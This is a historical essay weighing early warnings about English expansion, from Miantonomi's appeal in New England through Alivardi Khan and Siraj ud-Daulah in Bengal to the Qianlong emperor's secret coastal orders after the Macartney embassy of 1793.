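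Massasoit's peace with Plymouth was close to the reasonable gamble of the invented kingdom. In 1621 the Narragansett were a danger to him, while Plymouth's some fifty hungry colonists were not, and he kept the peace until he died about forty years later. Pokanoket Tribe's *The English Entered A Indigenous World* argues that the Pokanokets, Massasoit's own people among the Wampanoag, continued to shape the region through diplomacy long after Plymouth was founded. Massasoit could hardly have foreseen the migration to the neighbouring colony of Massachusetts Bay. Plimoth Patuxet Museums' *Excerpt from speech made by Narragansett sachem Miantonomi* reports that more than 20,000 English people arrived between 1629 and 1643.

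### Miantonomi's call for a common front

The first clear warning in New England came from the Pequots of what is now Connecticut. They had built a network of tributary peoples and, with Dutch traders, dominated the local fur trade. Their numbers had halved to about 4,000 by 1634, and some of their tributaries sided with the English to escape Pequot control. In the winter of 1636 to 1637, Pequot envoys urged the Narragansett to make peace with them. They said that the English would overrun the country in time, and that by helping to destroy the Pequots, the Narragansett would prepare their own ruin. William Bradford, a governor of Plymouth, recorded the argument and called it pernicious. He had little reason to invent a prediction that made English intentions look bad.

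The Narragansett joined the English anyway, since the Pequots were old enemies. In May 1637 English soldiers and their Native allies burned a fortified Pequot settlement at Mystic, killing 400 to 600 people, most of them women, children and old people. The Treaty of Hartford, which ended the war in 1638, divided the survivors between the Narragansett and the Mohegans, another English ally, and banned the name Pequot. It also required both allies to bring their disputes to the English instead of retaliating.

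Miantonomi, the Narragansett sachem who had accepted that treaty, was soon making the Pequots' argument himself. He visited the Montauketts of Long Island and told them to stop paying the English tribute in wampum, or shell beads. The Pequots had paid it too, he said, and the English had killed them. In about 1642 he came back with gifts and proposed a war. He said the Indians must be as united as the English, "otherwise we shall be all gone shortly". He told them that the English had taken the land, that their cattle and horses ate the grass, and that their hogs ruined the clam beds. Every Indian people was to attack the colonists forty days later, at a signal of three fires, sparing only the cows, which they would eat until the deer recovered.

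The speech survives because Lion Gardener, in *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*, wrote it down in 1660. Gardener was an English military engineer and a friend of Wyandanch, the Montaukett sachem. Wyandanch was away for the speech, but used a trick Gardener had taught him to learn from his own councillors what Miantonomi had said. The text is an English version, written some eighteen years later, of words that had passed through at least two other people. Gardener says he made a note at the time about the first visit, but does not say he did so for the speech.

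He also had a motive to exaggerate the plot, since in 1660 he was complaining that colonial governors ignored his warnings about the Narragansett. The grievances are more credible than the military plan, because he could have alarmed the governors without explaining that English hogs were spoiling Native food.

Gardener and Wyandanch reported the plan to Connecticut, and it collapsed. In May 1643 four of the colonies formed a military confederation. Later that year Uncas, the Mohegan sachem, captured Miantonomi. The confederation's commissioners advised Uncas to put him to death, and Uncas's brother killed him. Miantonomi had recognised the threat, as the Pequots had before him, but each had to persuade people who had more immediate reasons to side with the English.

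### Land, courts and King Philip's War

Over the next thirty years the English gained land mostly by purchase. Recent historians do not read the deeds as evidence that Native sellers misunderstood what they were giving up, though the deeds can give that impression. Drew Lopenzina's *Review of Our Beloved Kin* explains how the historian Lisa Brooks uses the names and family ties in deeds, treaties and petitions to recover Native politics. Most histories mention Weetamoo, who led the Pocasset Wampanoag, only on the eve of war, but Brooks's *Our Beloved Kin* uses the earlier deeds to show that she was a major diplomatic figure. A deed may therefore record an attempt to settle a boundary or protect the land that remained, rather than a failure to see a threat.

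The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *A new interpretation* reports that Brooks also drew on letters by Native people, although *Survival, Adaptation, and Bargains* holds that Native Americans left no written record of this period. Wampanoags had learned to write from the English, and *Inside and Out* describes them using writing to defend their autonomy.

In June 1675, about a week before the fighting began, Massasoit's son Metacom, whom the English called Philip, described his people's complaints to John Easton, the deputy governor of Rhode Island. His side said that when the English first came, Massasoit had been a great man and the English like a little child. Massasoit had protected them and let them have far more land than his own people now held. Metacom's side complained that English traders got Native sellers drunk and cheated them, and that English livestock trampled Native corn even after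 people had moved thirty miles away. They also said that colonial courts ignored Native witnesses against an Englishman but believed a single bad one against a sachem. None of these injuries alone was a good reason for war. Easton was a Quaker with little liking for Plymouth or Massachusetts, so he may have sharpened the complaints, but land deeds and court records support many of them.

That month a Plymouth court hanged three Wampanoags for murdering a Christian Indian who had informed on Philip, and war followed. By then New England had perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 colonists, and the south of the region had some 10,000 to 20,000 Native people. Estimates of the English dead range from about 600 to 2,500. Compared with the Virginia figures, these numbers show that Native attacks had less effect as the colonies grew.

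| | Colonists | Colonists who died | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege of Jamestown, 1609–10 | about 500 | 375 to 440, mostly of hunger | 75 to 88% |
| Attack of 1622 | about 1,250 | 347 | 28% |
| Attack of 1644 | about 4,800 | about 400 | 8% |
| King Philip's War, 1675–76 | 50,000 to 60,000 | 600 to 2,500 | 1 to 5% |

In Virginia the number of colonists grew about sixfold between the warning of January 1609 and the attack of 1622. In New England it had reached about 20,000 by 1640, according to Rhode Tour's *Canonicus and Miantonomi*, and it more than doubled between Miantonomi's appeal and Philip's war. The Native population fell over the same years, so an alliance in 1642 would have had much better odds than the one Philip assembled. But it would probably still have needed the Mohegans, who had prospered as English allies.

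The English colonies were in more danger in 1675 than the death toll alone suggests. Native forces attacked more than half of New England's towns and destroyed about a dozen. But the Mohegans and the surviving Pequots fought for the English, and the Mohawks, a powerful Iroquois people to the west, attacked Philip's men in early 1676. The Narragansett tried to stay out of the war until a colonial army burned their main refuge in December 1675, killing hundreds. At least 3,000 Native people died in the war, and the colonists sold perhaps a thousand more into slavery. In August 1676 a Native soldier serving with the English shot Philip.

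Historians have often called King Philip's War the major turning point in the decline of Native power in New England. *King Philip's War in Maine* reassesses that view from the northern front, where fighting continued until 1678. The peace there required English settlers to pay the Wabanaki, the local Algonquian peoples, a yearly tribute of corn.

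## Bengal, the Mughal court and the East India Company, 1686 to 1765

The English in Bengal were never as numerous as the settlers of Virginia and New England became. In 1756 the East India Company kept about fifty soldiers at Kasimbazar, its trading post beside the provincial capital, Murshidabad. William Watts, who ran the post, estimated that the nawab brought 30,000 men against it. His letters are in *Bengal in 1756-57* (Hill, 1905). By 1765 the Company had the right to collect the province's taxes. Before then, a nawab who wanted to get rid of the English had much better odds than Opechancanough or Philip, so errors of judgement could matter more in Bengal than in America.

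Bengal was the richest province of the Mughal Empire, whose dynasty had ruled most of northern India since the sixteenth century. The European companies came mainly for its cotton and silk cloth, which they bought with silver. The nawab was legally the emperor's governor, but by the 1740s he ruled as a king in practice while still claiming the emperor's authority.

### The war of 1686 to 1690

In 1651 the governor, Prince Shah Shuja, let the Company pay a fixed 3,000 rupees a year in place of customs duties, according to Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar's Farman*. Local officers often stopped its boats and charged duty anyway. They argued that the Company's employees were passing off their own goods as the Company's.

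In 1686 the directors in London tried to settle such disputes by force, sending ships and soldiers against the emperor Aurangzeb. The English burned part of the port of Hugli, but Mughal troops pushed them down the river into the delta, where fever killed many of them. On the west coast a Mughal admiral besieged the English base at Bombay. Book Excerptise's notes on Jadunath Sarkar's *History of Bengal* record that a second naval expedition to Bengal also failed. The English asked for peace, agreed to pay reparations and promised to expel John Child, their governor at Bombay. The court then invited them back because their trade was profitable. In 1690 they landed at Sutanuti, one of the three villages that grew into Calcutta.

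Aurangzeb's officials could reasonably conclude that they could beat the English whenever they had to and profit from them the rest of the time. In 1686 and 1687 his armies also conquered Bijapur and Golconda, two large southern kingdoms, and the Company's war was trivial by comparison. However, the settlement of 1690 left the English on a tidal river that their warships could enter, which mattered in 1757.

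English conduct at court gave officials no reason to reassess the English. *The Diplomatic Repertoires of the East India Companies in Mughal South Asia* (Van Meersbergen, 2019) examined about fifty diplomatic episodes between 1608 and 1717. It found that the English and the Dutch petitioned the emperor much as Indian subjects did and relied on Mughal patrons. The emperors made trading privileges depend on submission and service, which brought the companies into the empire's domestic politics. Child himself petitioned Aurangzeb in 1689, during the war.

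### The farman of 1717

In 1715 the Company sent an embassy under John Surman to ask the emperor Farrukh Siyar for wider privileges. It made little progress until its doctor, William Hamilton, cured the emperor of a serious illness. In 1717 the emperor issued a farman, or imperial order, that let the Company trade in Bengal without paying customs duties, in return for the same 3,000 rupees a year.

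Banglapedia lists further privileges that his chief minister added in separate instructions. The head of an English trading post could issue a pass, called a dastak, that took the Company's goods through the customs houses without inspection. The Company could also use the Murshidabad mint three days a week if this did not harm the nawab's interests, and acquire more villages around Calcutta if the provincial revenue minister agreed. Murshid Quli Khan, who governed Bengal, objected to the Company's use of the mint and particularly to the transfer of 38 villages.

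He had less control over the passes. They covered only the Company's own goods, but its employees used them for private trade and let Indian merchants use them too. Because a pass exempted a boat from inspection, customs officers could not easily tell whose cloth the boat carried. The government lost the duty on each cargo shipped under a misused pass. The Company's trade grew quickly, while its yearly payment stayed at 3,000 rupees.

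Murshid Quli Khan's objections count as organised resistance, since he used his authority to limit what the English could acquire. He was defending his revenue and his mint, and nothing on record suggests that he thought the English could take the province from him. Resistance in Bengal therefore began more than thirty years before the first warning.

### Greater dangers than the Company

After Aurangzeb died in 1707, his descendants fought repeatedly over the throne. Farrukh Siyar won it by defeating and killing his uncle. In 1719, two years after the farman, the ministers who had backed him deposed and killed him. In 1739 Nadir Shah, the ruler of Persia, did the Mughals far more harm than any European company had. He defeated the imperial army, occupied Delhi and carried off the imperial treasure, and his soldiers killed thousands of the city's people in a single day.

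Alivardi Khan became nawab of Bengal in 1740 by killing his predecessor in battle. Dalrymple's *The Two Mughal Princes Who Stood in the Way of the British* describes this as a coup planned and paid for by the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who controlled the province's finances. Soon afterwards the Marathas, a warrior power from western India, began to invade Bengal almost every year.

The most revealing Indian account of these wars is *The Seir Mutaqherin*, a Persian history that runs to 1783, by Seid-Gholam-Hossein-Khan (now usually spelled Ghulam Husain Khan). He was related to Alivardi and knew the court well. He describes how the Maratha prince Raghuji Bhonsle entered Orissa, which Alivardi also ruled, with 14,000 horsemen and demanded thirty million rupees to leave. Alivardi's own Afghan officers were almost as dangerous. His general Mustafa Khan rebelled, and the surviving rebels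 joined Raghuji, who then had 20,000 horsemen against Alivardi's 12,000. Other Afghans later murdered Alivardi's nephew, the governor of Patna.

Alivardi fought the Marathas hard and sometimes treacherously. In 1744 he invited their general Bhaskar Pandit to peace talks and had Mustafa Khan kill him and his officers there. He made peace only in 1751, when he gave up the revenues of Orissa and promised the Marathas 1.2 million rupees a year. The English, by contrast, were bringing silver into the province. Dalrymple quotes Alivardi's view that merchants were the kingdom's benefactors. From time to time Alivardi made the European companies help pay for the Maratha war, which they resented but did.

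### What Alivardi Khan foresaw

Alivardi's remark about events in the south is the best candidate for a first warning in Bengal. In the Carnatic Wars, which began in 1746, the French and English companies fought each other in south-eastern India and supported rival princes. In 1750 conspirators killed Nasir Jang, ruler of the large state of Hyderabad, while he was campaigning against the French. French troops then helped his nephew Muzaffar Jang take the throne. Muzaffar died within weeks, and the French replaced him with Salabat Jang.

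Bussy, the French commander in Hyderabad, wrote Alivardi a pompous letter on behalf of the French in Bengal. According to Ghulam Husain, Alivardi slighted the letter, but it made a great impression on him. He began to compare Nasir Jang with his own grandson and heir, Siraj ud-Daulah, who was imprudent and prone to quarrel with the English. He told a full gathering that once he died and Siraj ruled, "the hat-men would possess themselves of all the shores of Hindia". Indians called Europeans hat-men.

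In Dalrymple's version, however, visitors from the south brought Alivardi the news around March 1756, when he was dying. The letter cannot be earlier than 1751, so on either account he made the remark in the last five years of his life. That was at least sixty years after the founding of Calcutta, but before the English had taken anything in Bengal by force.

Ghulam Husain's account of the prediction has an obvious weakness, because he wrote it after the conquest and remarks that events had confirmed the prediction exactly. He insists that he heard it from Alivardi and that others who were present would support him. But in 1756 he had been at the court of Shaukat Jang, a cousin who was trying to take Siraj's throne, and a prophecy that blamed the loss of Bengal on Siraj's character suited a man who had chosen the other side. The English translation, which first appeared in 1789, is inaccurate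 in places, so the exact wording deserves some caution. Bussy's letter makes the story more believable, because it gives Alivardi a specific reason to think about Hyderabad, and someone inventing the story would hardly have needed one.

If the remark is genuine, Alivardi recognised the threat and thought Siraj's succession would bring it about. But he doted on Siraj and formally named him heir in 1754, although the court preferred another possible successor, Alivardi's son-in-law Nawazish Khan.

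Two other sayings of Alivardi's are weaker evidence than they seem. He told his general Mir Jafar that the Europeans were like bees, which gave honey but would sting a man to death if he disturbed the hive. The other was about Mustafa Khan's proposal to take Calcutta and kill all the English. Alivardi twice said nothing. When his sons-in-law supported the plan, he told them that Mustafa Khan was a soldier for hire who naturally wanted a war, and he asked what wrong the English had done him. He then pointed to a grassy plain, said that nobody could stop a fire there, and asked who could put out one that broke out at sea and came onto the land.

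Mustafa Khan died in 1745, so this conversation took place before the Carnatic Wars. Alivardi was weighing the risks of a war against an enemy with ships when he had no navy and the Marathas were in his province. His remarks about fire and bees show that he thought he had more to lose by attacking the English than by leaving them alone, as many prudent rulers would have thought in his place. They don't imply that he expected the English to rule Bengal.

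John Zephaniah Holwell, the survivor who told the story of the Calcutta dungeon, also reported a deathbed speech in which Alivardi urged his grandson Siraj not to let the Europeans have forts or soldiers. If genuine, the speech would be the clearest warning of all, but some of Holwell's colleagues doubted that Alivardi had made it. Dalrymple quotes different last words, in which Alivardi advised Siraj to avoid quarrels and follow his grandfather's conciliatory methods.

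### Siraj ud-Daulah and Calcutta

Alivardi died in April 1756. Britain and France were about to go to war again, and both companies had been working on their fortifications in Bengal. The nawab's government ordered the English to demolish their new works, but it is uncertain which nawab gave the order. Dalrymple says that Alivardi did, and that he sent the envoy Narayan Singh to Calcutta shortly before his death. Watts and his colleague Matthew Collet, writing to the Company's directors that July, dated both the visit and the order after Siraj's accession. The Dutch council at Hugli wrote on 5 July, in a letter that also appears in *Bengal in 1756-57*, that the English had ignored the prohibitions of "the young Prince". These writers were close to the events and had no obvious reason to attribute the order to the wrong nawab. If they were right, Alivardi worried about the Europeans but left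 it to Siraj to act.

Roger Drake, the governor of Calcutta, refused the letter brought by Siraj's envoy, Narayan Singh, and expelled him. Drake answered Siraj's order by saying that the English were only repairing a river wall and preparing to defend themselves against the French. According to Dalrymple, Narayan Singh returned asking what honour was left when "a few traders, who have not yet learned to wash their bottoms" could expel a ruler's envoy. Siraj, who was marching against Shaukat Jang, turned his army round and surrounded Kasimbazar.

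Watts came out to negotiate, and Siraj had him arrested. The nawab then demanded that Watts sign an undertaking with three terms:

- The English would level their new works at Calcutta within fifteen days.
- They would hand over subjects of the nawab who had taken refuge there. One of them was Krishna Das, the son of an official whom Siraj suspected of embezzlement.
- They would repay the duties that the government had lost if he could prove that they had given trade passes to people with no right to them.

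All three concerned the nawab's authority in his own province. Only the first dealt with military power, and none required the English to leave. On 1 June Siraj wrote to Khwaja Wajid, a rich merchant who carried messages between the two sides, that he would not expel the English if they accepted his conditions. But Hill's introduction to the documents describes him as determined to "extirpate" them. The difference between the letter and Hill's description may reflect Siraj's temper, which changed quickly.

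Watts and Collet thought that Siraj wanted money. His general Rai Durlabh had asked Watts for ten million rupees and then for two million. After taking Calcutta on 20 June, Siraj let the Dutch off with a payment of 450,000 rupees and the French with at least 300,000. But Watts and Collet had surrendered their own post without a fight, so they stood to benefit if people believed that Drake could have saved Calcutta by paying. In the parliamentary *Report from the Select Committee*, a witness says that careful inquiries among Siraj's chief officers in July 1757 failed to establish his motives. The Dutch and French payments are evidence against a general plan to disarm the Europeans. Hill points out that if Siraj had had such a plan, he would have destroyed the French and Dutch forts while his army surrounded them.

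The best evidence that Siraj underestimated the English is that he left the survivors from Calcutta at Fulta, further down the river, for six months. They had taken refuge there on ships and were short of food and dying of fever. A French and an English writer independently reported that Siraj believed Europe had no more than ten or twelve thousand men. The French writer, Jean Law, was head of the French post at Kasimbazar and on good terms with Siraj. Law explained that Siraj expected the English to come back humbly, with money in their hands, and ask for permission to trade. They had done almost exactly that in 1690.

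Siraj's mother, Amina Begam, is also said to have told him that fighting "mere merchants" was beneath his dignity. Seeing Calcutta should have made him doubt that description. According to a letter from the French settlement at Chandernagore, he was astonished at the quantity of arms in the fort, including more than 500 cannon. He admired the governor's house as fit for princes rather than merchants, and then had it pulled down.

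### Plassey

Siraj was unlucky in his timing, because a British naval squadron under Admiral Charles Watson and troops under Robert Clive were already in southern India, where the Company expected to fight the French. They sailed to Bengal and retook Calcutta in January 1757. In February Siraj made peace, restored the Company's privileges and allowed it to fortify Calcutta. Watson and Clive pledged in return to live in friendship with the nawab as long as he kept the terms, and the Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed their pledge. In March Watson and Clive captured Chandernagore, which removed the only European force that might have helped him.

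Even then, Siraj was worried about the Afghans as well as the English. Ahmad Shah Durrani, an Afghan king, had just occupied Delhi, and Siraj was so afraid of an advance on Bengal that he offered the English a monthly payment for military help.

Meanwhile, several of the most powerful people in Murshidabad wanted a new nawab. Siraj had demanded thirty million rupees from the head of the Jagat Seth bank and struck him when he said it was impossible. Ghulam Husain and European writers agree that Siraj also insulted his grandfather's commanders, and Mir Jafar and other officers once refused to march until he released the banker from prison. They had hoped for relief from Shaukat Jang, but he died fighting Siraj in October 1756. Law, quoted by Hill, wrote that this showed all Bengal that only the English could now bring about the change everyone wanted.

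The bankers and generals therefore had practical reasons to side with the Company. The Jagat Seths had already paid for one change of ruler, in 1740, and it had given them sixteen years of good government. They also did much business with the European companies. Mir Jafar wanted the throne. In the spring of 1757 the bankers and generals agreed with the English to replace Siraj with Mir Jafar, who promised the Company and its officers enormous payments. None of them is recorded as expecting the Company to rule Bengal afterwards, and it had not yet governed any large territory in India.

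On 23 June 1757, at Plassey, south of Murshidabad, Clive's 3,000 men faced an army of perhaps 50,000. Most of the nawab's soldiers served under Mir Jafar, Rai Durlabh and another conspirator, and did not fight. About twenty men died on the Company's side. Siraj fled, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed.

The plot went wrong for the conspirators when Clive's men examined the treasury and, The Gazette reported, found much less than they had expected. Mir Jafar was to pay half of what he owed quickly and the rest in three yearly instalments. Alivardi had come to power owing favours to bankers, who had no army, but Mir Jafar owed a large debt to the East India Company and needed its troops to keep his throne.

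### Mir Qasim and Buxar

Mir Jafar could not pay, and in 1760 the Company's council in Calcutta forced him out in favour of his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave the Company the revenues of three districts in exchange.

Mir Qasim understood his position better than the English expected. He moved his capital to Monghyr, about 200 miles further from Calcutta, reduced his spending and paid off most of his debts. He hired Armenian and European officers to train his infantry and set up workshops to make muskets and cannon. He was preparing to rule without the Company, and probably to fight it if he had to.

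Mir Qasim's quarrel with the Company began over trade passes. Since Plassey, Company employees had pushed into the inland trade in salt, tobacco and betel nut, where they claimed the 1717 exemption from customs duties for goods it had never covered. Mir Qasim complained to Henry Vansittart, the governor in Calcutta, that the employees' agents defied his officials and paid peasants a fraction of what their goods were worth. Vansittart agreed to a duty of nine per cent, but his own council rejected it. In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished customs duties for everyone, which cost him revenue but put Indian merchants on equal terms with the English. The council insisted that he tax his own subjects again, and war followed that summer.

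The Company's troops beat Mir Qasim's new army in a series of hard battles. As he retreated, he had the two heads of the Jagat Seth bank killed, along with most of his English prisoners at Patna. He then escaped to Awadh, the neighbouring state to the west, and allied with its ruler, Shuja ud-Daulah, and the emperor, Shah Alam. On 22 October 1764 their combined army of about 40,000 met some 7,000 Company troops at Buxar. At Plassey, a large part of the opposing army had agreed beforehand not to fight. The Company had no such agreement at Buxar but still won, with more than 800 of its men killed or wounded.

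### What Shah Alam sold in 1765

In August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. He also received the districts of Kora and Allahabad, where he could live under the protection of the Company's troops. Clive expected the Company to keep about 12 million rupees a year after paying the emperor, the nawab and the costs of government.

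In this exchange, Shah Alam gave up a claim to revenue he could not collect himself and gained an income and a place to live. Bengal had stopped sending its yearly revenue to the emperors in the 1740s, during the Maratha invasions, and had not resumed after the peace. As a prince and then as emperor, he had invaded Bihar to recover the province and failed. After Buxar he had no army that could try again. He had also been unable to live in Delhi since before his accession.

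Other Mughal rulers had been making similar bargains for years. In *The Power of Parwanas*, Hodges and Chatterjee (2022) call the grants that princes in southern India issued in the 1750s "a legal and political currency". Their main example is an order of January 1751 in which Muzaffar Jang, the new ruler of Hyderabad, gave the island of Divi to Joseph François Dupleix, the head of the French company in India. The order followed the usual Mughal form, except that it required nothing of Dupleix in return, not even loyalty. Muzaffar Jang needed French soldiers, and he had land and titles to offer for them.

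The emperor's documents kept their value only while people respected his name, so even men who ignored his wishes went on honouring them. Hodges and Chatterjee note that Salabat Jang seems to have held more ceremonies to receive imperial orders as his hold on power weakened, and that his French allies thought at least one of the orders was a forgery. The humble language of such texts was part of the exchange. Shah Alam's grant was a similar exchange, in which only the emperor could sell the Company a lawful title that other Indian rulers and European rivals would find hard to dispute.

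Shah Alam did not receive everything the Company had promised him. In 1771 he left for Delhi with a Maratha escort, and the Company soon stopped paying him and sold Kora and Allahabad to Awadh. But he did regain his capital, which he had no prospect of doing in 1764.

### When Bengal's loss became final

The point of no return for Bengal is better placed at Buxar in October 1764 than at Plassey in 1757, the traditional date. There is a good case for Plassey, since the Company chose the nawabs after it and used their debts to extract more territory each time. But one of those nawabs spent three years building an army to resist the Company, and found two allies when he lost. If the Company had lost at Buxar, it might have held Calcutta with its ships, but it would have had great difficulty keeping the interior. After 1765 Bengal's own taxes paid for the Company's army, and no later nawab had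 the money to raise an army of his own. Other Indian states, notably Mysore, could still fight the Company on fairly equal terms.

On this dating, Alivardi gave his warning at least eight years before the loss was final, and Siraj attacked Calcutta eight years before it. The attack succeeded, but Siraj did not then drive the ships from Fulta. In 1757 Siraj's commanders at Plassey had the best chance of stopping the Company, but they were using the Company to get rid of him.

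## The Qing court and the British embassy of 1793

By 1793 the East India Company had been collecting Bengal's taxes for 28 years. It also traded at Canton, the southern port where the Qing dynasty let Europeans do business. The Qing were Manchus who had conquered China in the seventeenth century, and their empire now reached into Tibet and Central Asia. That year a British ambassador, Lord Macartney, came to ask the Qianlong emperor for wider trading rights. Qianlong received him on 14 September at Rehe, his summer residence north of the Great Wall. Three weeks later Macartney left Beijing with none of the concessions he wanted.

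The embassy is best known for a few lines of the Qianlong emperor's reply, *Letter to George III, 1793*. He classed the British presents as tribute, wrote "I set no value on objects strange or ingenious", and added that he had no use for British manufactures. On the familiar reading, the court was too proud to see that Britain had become a great power, and it turned away Western science and industry partly because Macartney would not kowtow (kneel and touch his head to the ground). The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1922 that nobody understands China until this letter no longer seems absurd.

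### The demands and the secret orders

Harrison (2017) argues in *The Qianlong Emperor’s Letter to George III and the Early Twentieth-Century Origins* that the letter's famous lines are a poor guide to what Qianlong thought. In her view, he saw the embassy mainly as a security threat, and the British demands gave him good reason to.

Macartney asked for a permanent ambassador in Beijing, who could bypass the officials at Canton. He wanted British merchants to trade in Beijing and at more ports along the coast, and to pay lower taxes. He also asked for one of the Zhoushan islands, near the port of Ningbo, and for a piece of land near Canton. Granting all of this would have reduced Qianlong's revenue and given a foreign power two bases on his coast. Later British writers tended to summarize the requests as free trade and diplomatic relations, which made his refusal look like wounded pride.

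The emperor refused the British requests in two edicts. The first, which contains his famous boast, deals only with the request for a permanent ambassador. In the second, he answered the other requests one by one, noting that Macartney had submitted them "yesterday". Harrison treats the two edicts as one letter and the boast as a preamble to the refusal of all the demands. But by the emperor's own account, he wrote the boast before he had seen the request for an island. This error does little to weaken her argument, which is based on what he told his own officials.

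The second edict is a poor record of what the Qianlong emperor knew. In the standard English translation, he told George III that no British ship had ever called at Zhoushan. But HMS Lion, the embassy's heavily armed warship, was anchored there, and Qing officials soon received urgent orders to make it leave.

Just before Macartney left Beijing, the Grand Council, the emperor's inner circle of ministers, sent secret instructions to the governors of the coastal provinces. Qianlong warned them that England was "stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean", meaning Europe, and might make trouble now that he had refused its requests. The governors were to put on a show of force at the coastal forts and prepare to defend them. They were also to assess the islands around Zhoushan and near Macao, the Portuguese settlement close to Canton, and plan how to keep the English from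 occupying one. At Canton, the customs superintendent was to charge English merchants exactly the legal duties and stop his clerks from extorting money, because Qianlong wrote that even the smallest increase might give the merchants an excuse.

Officials carried out these orders while Macartney travelled south. They paraded large numbers of soldiers along his route, though British observers were unimpressed by the artillery. Two senior officials, Songyun and then Changlin, held trade talks with him to keep him hopeful without conceding any of the demands. Macartney came to regard Songyun as a friend, unaware that the emperor had authorised Songyun to use regional troops against the British if necessary. At sea, the captain of the Lion recorded that Chinese ships followed him down the coast and that people were throwing filth into their wells so that his crew could not take on water.

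These orders meet the definition of a warning because Qianlong judged that the English could take land from him. They are the best-documented early warning about the English in China, and measures to contain them began within days. Qianlong was thinking about the loss of an island, whereas Alivardi Khan had foreseen worse in Bengal but left the problem to his grandson. The China Project's *Lord Macartney, China, and the convenient lies of history* concludes that Qianlong feared what the British represented, but instructions about forts, anchorages and customs clerks don't establish that.

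### Forty-seven documents out of six hundred

The familiar story lasted surprisingly long, given how much it differs from the emperor's own papers. Harrison traces it first to the British, who were worrying about the kowtow before the embassy sailed. James Gillray's well-known cartoon of Englishmen bowing to the ground before a lounging emperor appeared before Macartney left London. Macartney's diary often mentions the kowtow, and his companion John Barrow made Macartney's refusal to perform it central to an influential book. Qing writers had other concerns. Two works on the defence and customs of Guangdong, the province around Canton, appeared in 1838 and 1839, and both included Qianlong's stern private orders about the English.

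The letter was little known until 1914, when Edmund Backhouse and J. O. P. Bland published a translation in a racy, best-selling history of the Qing court. By then the dynasty had fallen, and Chinese scholars wanted to explain why China had become weak. In the late 1920s a former Qing official, Xu Baoheng, edited the first volume of documents from the palace archives. Its 47 documents on the embassy remained the main Chinese source until 1996, when the First Historical Archives in Beijing published more than 600.

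Xu's selection starts with the letter announcing the embassy and ends with Qianlong's reply to the king, so it covers the months when officials were discussing gifts and ceremony but leaves out the military response. Xu printed three of the eight documents in the archive that concern the kowtow. Those three make up about 6 per cent of his collection, while all eight make up little more than 1 per cent of the later one. Several of the eight are only reprimands to an official for imagining that Macartney should kowtow to him personally.

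Part of the explanation is that much of the emperor's secret correspondence with his coastal governors was in a section of the archives that nobody had yet opened. But the order to strengthen the coast was in the section Xu was using. He said he wanted to print new material, which might explain why he left out an order that was already in print, but the letter to the king was already in print too. Harrison points to the politics of the time. Xu and his colleagues shared the anti-Manchu views of their generation, and early in 1928 the Nationalist army, which was hostile to both the Qing and foreign privileges, was marching on Beijing. Xu had also just bought Macartney's diary and a Japanese history that presented the embassy as a contest over ritual. His motives are harder to establish than the omissions themselves, but any of these influences would have encouraged him to leave this material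 out.

John K. Fairbank, who did more than anyone to establish Chinese history in American universities, had the same gap in his sources. He went to Beijing in 1935 intending to use Chinese sources as well as British ones, so he depended on what the archivists had chosen to print. *China's Response to the West* (1954), a textbook he wrote with Deng Siyu, presents the letter as the court's attempt to fit Western nations into an "outmoded tributary framework". Its abridged version of the letter omits the main British demands, so students could not see what Qianlong was refusing.

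In *The Immobile Empire*, the French politician and writer Alain Peyrefitte also attributed the embassy's failure to culture. He argued that the embassy could never have succeeded because the court had decided to refuse six weeks before the audience. The 1920s collection misled him on this point because its editors had confused the first edict with a routine reply that officials drafted on 3 August and later discarded. Peyrefitte later promoted and helped pay for the 1996 collection, which made the mistake easy to see.

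James Hevia's *Cherishing Men from Afar* (1995) is harder to dismiss. It also puts ritual at the centre, but as a political means by which the Qing court settled its relations with other rulers. One of Qianlong's orders supports this view. Before Macartney landed, the emperor forbade officials to give him the title used for the court's own imperial envoys, because it would imply that Britain was China's equal. Macartney had come to assert that equality, and Qianlong recognised and resisted the claim in the use of a title about two months before he ordered the forts to prepare. Harrison is right that the kowtow mattered less than people thought, but the court's concern with rank also helped it watch for rivals.

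### Three names for the British

Harrison grants that the court knew very little about British expansion elsewhere. Matthew Mosca has done the most to explain why. In *The Qing State and Its Awareness of Eurasian Interconnections, 1789–1806* (2014), he argues that the Qing preferred to deal with each foreign country at a single point on the frontier, through the senior official there. Russians traded at Kiakhta, on the Mongolian border, and the British at Canton. This made it easy to watch a country, cut off its trade in a quarrel, and know which official to blame. But an official on one frontier had no duty to know about the others, and the same foreigners might turn up on several frontiers under different names.

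In 1792 and 1793 the British turned up on three.

| Frontier | Local name for the British | What officials there learned |
|---|---|---|
| Canton | Yingjili | In October 1792, that the king was sending an embassy by sea |
| Mongolia | Anggiling | Early in 1793, from a Russian officer, that this country's ruler had sent an envoy to ask for a site in Guangdong |
| Tibet | Pileng | In 1793, that this people traded at Canton and had sent a tribute mission by sea |

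Yundondorji, the official who supervised the Russian trade from Mongolia, did not recognise the name Anggiling. He seems to have thought that the country's people had never traded at Canton. When his report reached Beijing, the court identified the country as Yingjili, whose embassy it was already expecting.

Qing officials had more trouble identifying the British in the reports from Tibet. The Gorkhas, who ruled Nepal, had invaded Tibet and looted a rich monastery in 1791, and Qianlong sent an army under Fuk'anggan to drive them out. By the autumn of 1792 the army was about a day's journey from Kathmandu. During the campaign Fuk'anggan contacted neighbouring powers, including a "tribe" called the Pileng. These were the British in Bengal, and their name came from the Persian and Tibetan words for a Frank, or European. Their leader replied that his country traded at Canton, but no Qing official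 could remember a ship from any such place.

The British were more involved in this war than the word "tribe" suggests. *Who Won the War?* (Michaels and Xu, 2026) describes how the governor general in Calcutta wrote to advise the Gorkha king to stay on good terms with the emperor, and arranged to send Captain William Kirkpatrick to help mediate. The East India Company, which employed the merchants at Canton, was offering to settle a war on the border of Tibet while Macartney was on his way to China. Yet an official at Canton could fear the English for their warships and their complaints about duties without having heard of Kirkpatrick, and a general in Tibet could exchange letters with the Pileng without wondering what their ships might do at Zhoushan.

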